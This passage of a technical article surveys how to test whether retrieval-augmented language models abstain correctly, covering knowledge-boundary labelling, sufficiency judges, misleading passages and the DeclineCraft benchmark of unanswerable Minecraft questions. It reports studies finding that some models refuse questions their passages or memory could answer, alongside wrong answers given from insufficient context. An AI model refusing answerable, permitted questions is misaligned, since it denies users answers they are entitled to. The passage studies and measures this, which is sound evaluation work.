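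Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't prove ignorance either. A model asked repeatedly how many allergens a label must list may give different numbers because the rules vary by country and the question doesn't name one. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous prompt, and notes that many methods measure the two together.

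The same caution applies to a newer approach that searches for the boundary instead of labelling a fixed list of questions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to generate questions on both sides of a model's boundary, and report results comparable to human-made datasets. They count a question as inside the boundary if the model can answer it confidently, so a tester who wants to use these questions for RAG would still need to check the confident answers, which may be wrong, against a reference.

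Agreement is still worth recording alongside correctness because it divides the unknown questions into two groups. When the model's wrong answers to a question vary, it is probably guessing, and the system has some internal sign that it should abstain. That sign is much weaker when the wrong answers all agree, so a test with few such questions could make a system look better at abstaining than it is.

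### Marking the answers

Most testers use a program to check whether each answer matches the reference. Sun and colleagues justify their matching by citing earlier work that found about 90% agreement with human judgments. Gekhman and colleagues use exact match, which is stricter, and checked 100 answers that their program had rejected. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were either more specific or less specific than it. This 90% covers only rejected answers, whereas the agreement figure that Sun and colleagues cite covers accepted answers too.

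The harm from marking errors depends on the threshold. Under a ten-out-of-ten rule, one wrongly rejected answer makes a known question count as unknown. If the program rejected 10% of correct answers at random, a model that was always right would pass only 35% of the time. In practice the errors probably cluster on particular questions, such as ones where the model always writes "Britain" and the reference answer is "United Kingdom". A list of accepted alternatives will fix those errors, which would persist however many answers were sampled.

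When a rule needs only one correct answer, the danger is accepting a wrong one. If a grading program accepted 1% of wrong answers, a model that answered a question wrongly 170 times would still have an 82% chance of having at least one answer accepted. Exact match suits Gekhman and colleagues' method because it almost never accepts a wrong answer. Searching for the reference answer anywhere in the reply is riskier, because it would accept "Eight, although some lists give nine" when the reference is "nine".

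### Prompts, guesses and reasoning

The wording of the prompt can also change the label. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* writes Q_k for the set of all questions, with their answers, that could test a piece of knowledge k. A tester can try only some of them. Knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the model's probability of answering correctly exceeds a threshold for every question tried. It is prompt-sensitive if the probability exceeds the threshold for some question in Q_k but not for every question tried. If it doesn't exceed the threshold for any question in Q_k, the survey calls the knowledge unknown to that model.

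Under these definitions, adding wordings can shrink the set of facts that pass every wording and enlarge the set that pass at least one, but never the reverse. A test with a single wording can't distinguish the two sets. Repeating it with ten random seeds doesn't help, because the seeds change the sampling but not the prompt. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model's performance can vary with the prompting strategy, so their labels may not capture the true boundary of what the model knows.

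The "maybe known" grade gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. Greedy answers involve no random sampling, so when Gekhman and colleagues got a correct greedy answer from one prompt and a wrong one from another, the worked examples must have caused the difference. The model named the capital of Toledo District as "Belmopan" or, correctly, "Punta Gorda", depending on the examples. Such questions made up 23% of the total and about half of those the model ever answered correctly in greedy mode. The prompts all used the same format and kind of example, so changing the instruction or the wording of the question might have a larger effect.

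Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, particularly on questions with few possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues graded as unknown only 5% of 7,890 questions asking which country something is in, compared with 53% of 7,921 questions asking where someone was born. The model probably did know more about countries, because all ten greedy answers were correct for 56% of the country questions. But chance may have helped too, since a program picking at random from 200 countries would name the right one at least once in 170 tries about 57% of the time.

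A stricter threshold rules out most lucky guesses, since ten random answers to a yes-or-no question will all be correct only about once in 1,024 trials. But a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a Minecraft tool accepts an enchantment will still score ten out of ten on every such question whose answer is yes. A tester can catch this habit by including matched questions whose answer is no, or by checking how well a program would score if it always gave the most common answer.

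A model can answer some questions from memory only if it reasons first. It may fail to say when the discoverer of *Y. pestis* was born if it must answer immediately, but succeed if it can first name Yersin and then recall his date of birth. For HotpotQA's multi-step questions, Sun and colleagues set the model's boundary with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering. They do not report how many labels this changed. If a tester labels questions from immediate replies but lets the tested system reason, some correct answers that the system reasons out from memory will count as failures to abstain. It is safest to label questions with the same instructions and reasoning setting used in the test, and remove only the passages.

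Removing the passages also changes the prompt. When Sun and colleagues added unhelpful passages, the original LLaMA-2-7B answered only 85.8% of its model-only questions correctly, although it had answered each of them correctly ten times out of ten without passages. The tester should keep the "known" label on the other 14.2%, because failing to give a known answer when the passages are unhelpful is the fault that the denoise rate measures.

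### Separate labels for each model

As the counts for Natural Questions showed, a tester can't use one model's labels for another. A newer model can also have fewer known questions. On TriviaQA, Sun and colleagues classed 5,647 questions as known for LLaMA-2-13B but only 4,950 for the newer LLaMA-3-8B. Even if two models had equal totals, their known questions could differ. Models also make different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

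Fine-tuning can also make a model's own labels out of date. Sun and colleagues labelled their test questions with the original LLaMA models but tested versions that had been trained further. Shin and colleagues labelled questions with the same model they were going to train, rather than a different one, but those labels still describe the model before training.

Labels of what a model knows can become inaccurate after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions that it had not known and tested it on other questions. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when they stopped training at the best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. In separate experiments with mixed training data, accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training had not included. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations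 in LLMs* (2025) cites related earlier work in which a model that had learned new facts became more likely to produce their answers even in unrelated contexts.

Fine-tuning can also make knowledge easier to recall. Training on "maybe known" questions gave 69.9% accuracy on other "maybe known" questions, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. The fall to 55.8% is an extreme case, and typical abstention training is much milder. Sun and colleagues made three passes through their data, and Shin and colleagues made one. Many of their examples also put the answer in the prompt, which may do less harm than training the model to produce an answer it hasn't been shown. A small change in accuracy is more likely than a large drop, but even a small change could matter when two systems differ by only a few points.

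The obvious remedy is to label the questions again with the finished model. This takes little compute, since ten short answers to each of 3,000 questions come to 30,000 replies. But if the training taught the model to abstain, the new labels may mark a question as unknown when the model knows the answer but declines to give it. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to training questions the model did not know with "I don't know". The resulting model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of the whole test. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

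Labels taken from the first model's ordinary replies would therefore hide its needless abstentions. The tester can reduce this problem by telling the finished model to give its best guess during labelling, but a model that abstains very often may still refuse, so the labels from before training are worth keeping too. The tester can compute the main score from questions whose label is the same both times and report the others separately, since a change from known to unknown could mean the model either lost the fact or learned to withhold it.

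## Finding out whether the passages support the answer

People and programs disagree about what a passage supports, so labelling the passages may not be easier than labelling the model, even though a tester can read the passages. A tester can sort questions into cells by checking the passages against the reference answer, but a system deciding whether to abstain needs a check that works without that answer.

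### Three tests of support

The test that needs the least compute is string match, in which a program searches the passages for the reference answer. A reference judge is a language model that is given the question, the passages and the reference answer, and checks whether the passages state or imply that answer. A sufficiency judge is given only the question and the passages, and checks whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

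Each test can pass text that another rejects, although the tests seem to get stricter in that order. String match requires only the right words, the reference judge requires those words to answer the question, and the sufficiency judge has to find an answer without seeing the reference answer. Suppose the question is how many food allergens U.S. labels must declare, and the reference answer is "nine". The table shows the verdict each test should give on some invented search results.

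| Retrieved text | String match | Reference judge | Sufficiency judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine in ten parents of allergic children read food labels." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "The allergens that U.S. labels must declare are milk, eggs, fish, shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "U.S. labels must declare eight major allergens." | Fail | Fail | Pass |
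| One page that gives eight and another that gives nine, neither dated | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The sentence about parents contains "nine" by coincidence, which is common with numbers and other short answers. The list doesn't contain the word, but anyone can count its items. The page that gives eight would fully satisfy a reader who didn't know the law had changed. With the two undated pages, a reference judge finds the expected answer, nine, but a reader without the reference couldn't choose between them.

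*Divide-Then-Align* mixes two of these tests. Its formula for the retriever's boundary amounts to string match, and its description of the test set also refers to whether the passages contain the answer, but Sun and colleagues label questions with a reference judge, GPT-4o. The published cell counts probably come from GPT-4o, since they describe that procedure in detail. A reader who programmed the formula would put some questions in different cells.

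Sun and colleagues had three people label 100 sets of question, passages and answer. The majority label agreed with GPT-4o on 93 sets and with answer matching on 76. In one disagreement with GPT-4o, the question was what money to take to the Bahamas, and the passage mentioned that the government introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966. GPT-4o accepted this as support, but the annotators wanted a more explicit statement. A judge that knows the answer may be generous in this way because it only has to connect the passage to "Bahamian dollar", not work out the currency from the passage alone.

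Even a 7% error rate in the labels can distort a small cell. For LLaMA-2-7B on Natural Questions, the model-only cell holds 40 questions and the "both" cell holds 204. If the judge wrongly rejected 7% of the good passages, about 15 of the 40 model-only questions, over a third, would belong in "both". A tester can check 40 questions by hand and should do so before reporting a denoise rate on them.

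### What counts as sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the sufficiency test and built a judge for it. (The article by Rashtchian and Juan summarises this study.) The context is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. "Plausible" means that the answer could be an answer to that question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a system can apply the test while it is running, and mistakes in the reference answers don't affect the label.

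A reference judge tests something closer to entailment, which is whether the context supports an answer fixed in advance. A context that entails an answer is also sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer from the reference.

Joren and colleagues also give rules for hard cases. A reader may combine facts from the context but may not add missing connections. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born, unless the context also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If the context leaves several answers open, it must also include enough information to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille is enough to identify the country as France.

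Read literally, the formal definition would count the context in the Ali example as sufficient even without the sentence about the train, because France is already a plausible answer. A tester should use the study's stricter plain-language version, which requires enough information for "a definitive answer" and excludes inconclusive or contradictory contexts. The train clue also depends on knowing that no railway crosses the Atlantic, so a sufficiency judge, like a tester applying the passages-only rule, has to allow some background knowledge.

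### How accurate are the judges?

Joren and colleagues tested their judge on 115 pairs of question and context, which people had labeled without seeing the reference answers. They made the set difficult by including contexts that were closely related to the question but insufficient. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example. They prompted it to list and answer the smaller questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, before giving a label. The prompt also included a date for the question, which might help with an old page if the page indicates how old it is.

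| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| String match | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

Precision is the share of contexts a method passed that were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that it passed. The rates imply that the best judge missed four sufficient contexts and wrongly passed four insufficient ones. String match missed 15 and wrongly passed seven. Its more common error on this set was therefore to reject good evidence, as it would with the list of nine allergens, even though the method seems lenient.

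With only 115 pairs, the best judge's true accuracy on similar material could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A judge can also label the same passage differently on different runs. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a model that assessed one passage twice for a question about Metallica's earnings from a 2004 tour. On one run it found only the band's total earnings for the year and labelled the passage insufficient, but on the other it read the $43.1 million as tour earnings and labelled the passage sufficient. The paper proposes having the model name the missing fact and then checking separately whether the passage contains it, which guards against reporting a fact as missing when it is there. A tester can also run the judge several times and read the passages on which its labels differ.

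A much newer model scored lower on a harder test. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) collected pairs of examples from six datasets. In each pair, only one example's passage contained enough information to answer its question. Some pairs had the same question with different passages, and others had the same passage with different questions. They scored each method by the share of pairs in which it rated the sufficient example higher, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784 with the prompt from *Sufficient Context*.

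For a judge that only answers yes or no, this score equals the average of its accuracy on the two sides. GPT-6 Luna therefore labelled about 78% of cases correctly, against 93% for the 2024 judge on its own test. The gap is probably due to harder cases rather than a worse judge. The two sides of these pairs are much alike, and Luna gave both the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of the errors may also be faults in the data, since removing a passage that annotators marked as necessary doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are insufficient. Still, high accuracy on one set of questions doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another, so a tester needs to check the judge against a hand-labelled sample from the test being built.

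In 1,796 of the same pairs, all from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four facts, the answer string occurs on both sides. String match can't tell the two sides apart, so it would score exactly 0.5 on these pairs, while GPT-6 Luna scored 0.730.

### Even standard datasets often lack the evidence

Joren and colleagues applied their judge to three public datasets, limiting each context to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They found the following shares of insufficient context.

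| Dataset | Questions used | Source of the context | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 452 | Web pages chosen by people | 22.6% |
| HotpotQA | 500 | Top five search results | about 56% |
| MuSiQue | 500 | 20 passages supplied with each question | 55.4% |

Raising the context limit to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. The MuSiQue figure is odd because the questions came from the part of the dataset that its makers class as answerable from the supplied passages. For more than half of these questions, either the makers' label or the judge's is wrong. The judge may be too strict about questions that need several steps, since its accuracy was measured on a set that also included one-step questions.

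### How models replied

The next table shows how often each model answered correctly when the judge passed the context and when it failed it.

| Model | FreshQA: sufficient / insufficient | MuSiQue: sufficient / insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient / insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
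| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset but didn't guarantee a correct answer, so better search alone would not remove all the errors. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In other cases the source and the reference answer disagreed, so the model may have read the passage correctly and still been marked wrong.

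For the 115 pairs that people labelled, Joren and colleagues also give exact shares for abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
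| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

When contexts in the hand-labelled set were insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time, but 15% to 40% of the replies were still wrong. The set has only 52 such contexts, so each reply moves these percentages by about two points. On the larger datasets, Joren and colleagues report that models with insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. The balance between abstention and error clearly differs between the two sets of results, although the researchers call them consistent.

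The models also abstained less with retrieval than without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Some of the fall is desirable, though, because a model should stop abstaining once it receives the answer. The wrong answers given with insufficient context are better evidence of overconfidence.

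### Right answers from insufficient context

GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions whose context the judge had found insufficient. Joren and colleagues read such cases and sorted them by cause. They believe the main cause is knowledge from training, and questions answered that way belong in the model-only cell. But some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages.

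Some of the remaining correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that guesses has about an even chance of being right about whether a total eclipse will cross the United States this year, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases the passages supply part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. For example, one question asks which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles, so the model needs to know the role already. The baker's question about tahini is similar, because neither source alone was enough to answer it.

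The remaining causes are ambiguous questions that the model happened to interpret as intended, questions that need long cross-referencing, and mistakes by the judge or the grader. A tester needs the model label to tell lucky answers from ones the model knew. The judge's mistakes seem to matter too, because the models were right on only 8% to 23% of the insufficient contexts in the hand-labelled set.

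### What later models do

All the models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Chen and colleagues tested 12 more generators, including several from the later Qwen3 family, on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Larger models didn't consistently do better. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases and Qwen3-32B 48.7%, although Qwen3-14B also refused many more of the sufficient ones.

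These are open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest systems of 2026 behave. Chen and colleagues also cut passages at 1,600 characters, which may have removed the answer from some contexts they labelled as sufficient and made a few refusals correct. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, scored notably high on abstention in both Japanese and English, but it also tended to abstain when a valid answer was possible. In 2024 the problem was mostly wrong answers, but later tests also find needless refusals.

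### Choosing which answers to give

A system could run a sufficiency judge on every question and abstain whenever the judge labels the passages insufficient. This would implement the passages-only rule, but under the either-source rule it would discard every answer from memory that the passages don't support, including many of GPT-4o's correct answers on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the judge's label with the model's confidence in its own answer, a method they call selective generation.

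For open-weight models, they measure confidence with P(True). The model produces 20 answers, and further prompts ask it five times whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues used P(True) with the reference answer, but here the model assesses its own. For Gemini and GPT, where so many calls would be expensive, the model names its two likeliest answers and gives a probability for each. The sufficiency label comes from FLAMe, which is cheaper to run than Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The printed prompt for FLAMe has its two labels swapped, so anyone who copies it should swap them back.)

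A logistic regression, which turns several inputs into one probability, then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · confidence + c · sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the method learns a, b and c from questions with known answers. The system abstains when P(wrong) is too high. Suppose a model is 60% confident in two answers, the first with sufficient passages and the second without. A system using confidence alone must treat them alike, while the combined method can give the first and withhold the second.

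Joren and colleagues report coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over five points at about 70% coverage, or three to four more correct answers among the roughly 70 given for every 100 questions. Gemma 2 27B gained over ten points on HotpotQA, but only at the settings with the highest accuracy, where the system generally answers few questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, there was no gain because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

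Selective generation leaves the answers unchanged and only improves the choice of which ones to show. FLAMe also processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and classifies it as sufficient if any one chunk is sufficient, so it can miss evidence spread over two chunks. This may matter most on datasets like MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

### Finding the gap before the model answers

A system that could detect missing evidence before writing a reply could skip the reply and search again. The search step already gives each passage a relevance score, so the simplest idea is to abstain when the best score falls below a threshold. But a page that doesn't support an answer, like the one on nut allergy symptoms, can still score highly. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tested a threshold on searches through software code. When the test included artificially altered queries, one method's success rate rose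 from 0.461 to 0.496. When it used only natural queries, the threshold improved none of the methods.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations that make sufficiency hard to judge. Suppose the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The passages may cover only part of the question, for example by naming Bong Joon-ho as the director but not giving his birth year. They may be on topic but not contain the answer, as with a page about the film's awards. Or one passage may name the director and another give his birth year, so answering requires both. The evidence is sufficient in this last case, but a checker that reads one passage at a time could miss that.

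The RINSE method has a separate reader for each situation. One reader splits the question into short overlapping pieces and tries to match each piece in the passages. Another looks for a stretch of text that scores higher than a "no answer" option. The last is a small language model that reads the question with the five best passages, and RINSE takes its score from the model's internal activity, without generating any text. RINSE corrects each score for the number of passages, puts the scores on a common scale and adds them with equal weight. This takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one A100 processor.

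RINSE scored 0.837 on the six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.746 for Self-RAG, the best earlier method. Its worst result was on SQuAD 2.0, where it scored 0.684 and Luna scored 0.799. On results from two real search methods, RINSE was only slightly ahead of Luna, at 0.813 to 0.800. The scoring also favors RINSE, because its graded scores rarely tie, while Luna's yes-or-no labels often do.

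A good ranking within pairs doesn't provide a reliable cut-off for abstaining. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE to decide whether to call their 12 generators, the generators answered an average of 51.1% of cases with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of cases with sufficient evidence, down from 86.1%. If half of all searches find enough evidence, using RINSE prevents about six unsupported answers per 100 questions and loses about four supported attempts. If 90% of searches find enough, it prevents about one unsupported answer and loses about seven supported attempts.

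Checking the evidence is still worthwhile because a model's confidence can be a poor indicator of whether the passages support its answer. NeoQA consists of questions about invented news events, which no model could have learned in training. Chen and colleagues found that four methods that generate an answer and then assess it scored only 0.503 to 0.520 on these questions, while RINSE scored 0.773. Those four methods used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might assess its answers better.

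### Sufficient evidence can be false

A sufficiency judge can't tell whether a passage is true. When *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models only a false passage, they gave the false answer 75.4% of the time, answered correctly 17.9% of the time and abstained 6.4% of the time. With only a true passage, they answered correctly 98.7% of the time. A convincing false passage misled the models because they mostly read well. A second version of the test instructed them to follow the context, which made the false answer the one they were supposed to give.

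*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a similar trap but expects abstention. It replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A sufficiency judge should pass the altered passage, because it still contains an answer. A model has reason to doubt the passage only if it already knows something about the subject. Two of the five methods tested do draw on that knowledge, by comparing the model's reply with the one it gives without passages. Under the either-source rule, only a model that doesn't know the correct answer should abstain, and that model has little chance of noticing the change.

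Relevance, sufficiency and truth are therefore separate properties. Passages are relevant if they concern the subject of the question, and sufficient if they contain enough for a definite answer, even a false one. From here on, "strong evidence" means retrieved passages that are sufficient and whose answer is correct. In the table of allergen passages, only the list of nine is strong evidence.

A tester can run both judges and count the evidence as strong only if both pass it. If only the sufficiency judge passes it, the passages probably support a wrong answer. If only the reference judge does, the passages may conflict, as the two undated pages do, or the judge may have needed the reference to identify the connection. *Divide-Then-Align* still counts such a question as supported, because its labels depend on the reference judge alone, but refusing to answer it is easier to defend than refusing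 when the evidence is strong.

The reference answer can also be wrong. If a dataset still gives eight allergens, a correct, current page would look misleading, and a system that repeated the page would be marked wrong. The tester should check the date of the reference before attributing a disagreement between the judges to bad retrieval.

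## Writing questions that neither source can answer

A model may be able to answer a question from its training even after a tester deletes every document that contains the answer. The question then belongs in the model-only cell, where abstaining is an error under the either-source rule. To fill the "neither" cell reliably, the tester needs questions about facts that the model could not have learned.

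### Removing or changing documents

The simplest method is to take an answerable question and delete the documents that contain its answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng et al., 2026) used this method to test how search systems behave when the answer is missing, and counted correct answers given despite the removal separately, as "gold leak". Such leaks were likely because a model with no retrieval had already answered 51% of the questions correctly, averaged over the paper's three datasets. If the questions with deleted documents were typical, about half of them belonged in the model-only cell.

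In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products, one of them sold by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They used 1,000 factual questions and collected one web page for each. For 18 of the questions, the page turned out not to state the answer, so they used these to check whether a product would answer from memory. They asked each product each of the 18 questions three times. The products attempted an answer in 74 of the 162 trials, and 45 of those answers were correct. The study's scoring subtracts four points for each of the 45, the same as for a wrong answer. This fits the passages-only rule, which the study adopts, but the either-source rule would probably accept most of them.

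Deleting one document may also leave the answer elsewhere in the collection. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied a related shortcut, labeling a question unanswerable whenever the search misses every document that the dataset lists as containing the answer. They ran four search methods on questions from conversations and had a language model check the results. The shortcut's labels were wrong more often when the search was better. Searches that missed every listed document had still found the answer in another document 28% of the time with the weakest method and 72% with the strongest. In the three cases they tested, a small model answered 62% to 67% of these questions correctly with the passages and 1% without them, so the answers seem to have come from the passages.

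Another method keeps the collection intact and changes the passages the model receives. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* replaces the supporting passages with five others that the search ranked highly but that don't contain the answer. It treats abstention as the only correct reply, as it also does when it alters passages to replace the right answer with a wrong one. However, the questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and models know some of the answers. The study also asks each question with no passages, and a tester could use such a run to remove the questions the model can already answer.

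A model can't have memorized facts about invented subjects, such as the fictional news events in NeoQA. But a model that says these events never took place is correct, so invented subjects can't be used to test whether a model wrongly denies that something real exists, which is a common fault.

### Facts newer than both sources

Dates offer a way to find real facts that neither source contains. Let f be the date when a fact first became public, m the date of the newest text in the model's training data, and d the date of the newest document in the collection. Neither source can state the fact if

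f > max(m, d)

If a question relies on recent news, that news must be newer than both the documents and the model's training data, so freezing the documents is not enough. UAEval4RAG's questions about news missing from its database meet this condition only for models whose training stopped before the news came out. Because later models will learn these facts, a test needs either a regular supply of new questions or a record of each fact's date, so that the tester can drop questions that are too old for a particular model.

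Developers often publish a knowledge cut-off, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but it can be misleading. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model's effective cut-off often differs drastically from the reported one and can vary between sources of text in its training data. A tester can estimate where a model's knowledge ends by asking about events with known dates, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) does. In that benchmark, Grok-4 did well on events from 2021 to late 2024, but on later events its performance dropped and its refusals rose sharply. A refusal doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the knowledge, because developers may train it to decline all questions about events after its declared cut-off.

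### How DeclineCraft builds its questions

Thakur and colleagues apply the date condition to the Minecraft wiki, which records when contributors created and edited each page. Their search collection contains 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The facts for unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created between April 2025 and September 2026. The researchers left out pages that existed before the cut-off and changed later. They also removed pages about proposed and announced features, because players sometimes hear about an item long before it enters the game.

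The same steps produce 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. A language model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, reads three random passages from the old collection and writes a short scenario, such as riding a horse towards a fence gate. The program then picks at random one of the five passages most similar to the scenario, searching the old collection for an answerable question and the new pages for an unanswerable one. The model lists up to six facts from that passage that are missing from a comparison text. The comparison text is the three passages used to write the scenario if the question is answerable, and the three old passages most similar to the new one if it is unanswerable. The program chooses one of the facts at random, and the model writes a question that requires it. In the copper horse armor question, the rider asks how many armor points the item would give.

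Using the same steps for both kinds of question keeps their wording similar. Otherwise, a model could learn to abstain based on wording alone. The program also rejects questions containing words such as "new" or "recently". Thakur and colleagues checked the result by training a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds from their text. With all words found in wiki page titles removed, it scored 0.57, close to the chance score of 0.5. With those words left in, it scored 0.80, because many of the unanswerable questions can be identified by the names of new items.

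A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, then checks each question against ten passages from the old collection. It keeps an answerable question only if the passages contain the answer and the scenario doesn't. For an unanswerable question, it searches once for the fact and once for the question, and rejects the question if either search finds the answer. These searches are needed because a page created after the cut-off can repeat an old fact. In a trial with a different checking model, 17% to 20% of the draft unanswerable questions failed for that reason.

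Finally, the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They found none with an answer in the old collection but replaced 21 that made no sense in the game, including one about a creeper wielding a diamond sword.

The scenario makes abstaining harder because it draws the search towards familiar material. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages behind the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested correctly abstained more often, and the average rate rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. People often include such background in their questions, so testing only bare questions may make a system look more cautious than it is in use.

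### Checking whether the answers leaked

Eleven of the 27 models tested have no published training cut-off and came out after 31 March 2025. Six of these are Qwen3 models from April 2025, so their training data could include almost nothing written after 31 March. The training data for the three Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, could include much more.

Thakur and colleagues therefore asked every model the 300 unanswerable questions without passages and graded the replies against answers from the new pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its published cut-off is June 2024. The researchers attribute its score to good guesses based on older game rules, such as that a copper tool works like an iron one. None of the models without a published cut-off scored higher, and the Qwen3.5 models averaged 8.9%. The researchers conclude that the audit gives no evidence that these models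 had learned the new pages.

This audit would detect a model that had learned most of the new pages, but not one that had learned only a few. A model that would otherwise score 8% could have learned the answers to another 5% of the questions and still score well below 19.8%. A more sensitive check would compare a model's scores on pages from before and after the model's release, since it can't have learned the later ones.

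A tester should also separate questions with few possible answers, since a model may guess the answers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) did this when it asked six leading models every question in a test on document collections without giving them the documents. It estimates that guessing on yes-or-no and two-option questions would answer about 3% of the whole test correctly. The models got more than half of those questions right, which suggests that they knew some of the answers. *DeclineCraft* reports a single score per model across all question types, so a reader can't make the same comparison.

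If a model always guessed the answer to a question correctly by analogy with an older item, Sun and colleagues' sampling test would label the question as known, but *DeclineCraft* would still require the model to abstain.

### Three replies about one unfamiliar item

*DeclineCraft* distinguishes abstaining from denying in the replies about copper horse armor. The search returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B's reply that it would need to know whether a copper version existed counts as an abstention because it expresses doubt without ruling the item out. Qwen3 32B denied that the item existed and gave the figure for golden horse armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B invented a value without passages but abstained when given them.

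Qwen3's denial was true of the game in March 2025, but Thakur and colleagues count it as a failure because the armor may exist by the time the user asks. A player who has the armor would notice the mistake at once, but a program that passes the reply to another system might not detect it.

Some replies say that the context lacks the answer and then add that the item isn't part of Minecraft. *DeclineCraft* labels such a reply a premise denial. Another language model assigns the labels, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled replies. The annotators, working separately, agreed less with one another. Most of their disagreements involved these mixed replies, so the boundary between doubting and denying is the least certain part of the scoring.

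### What the first search changes

The 27 models make 40 configurations because 13 of them ran both with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before replying. The table shows the averages. The figures for invented answers are what remains after subtracting the other two kinds of reply.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained correctly | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
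| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
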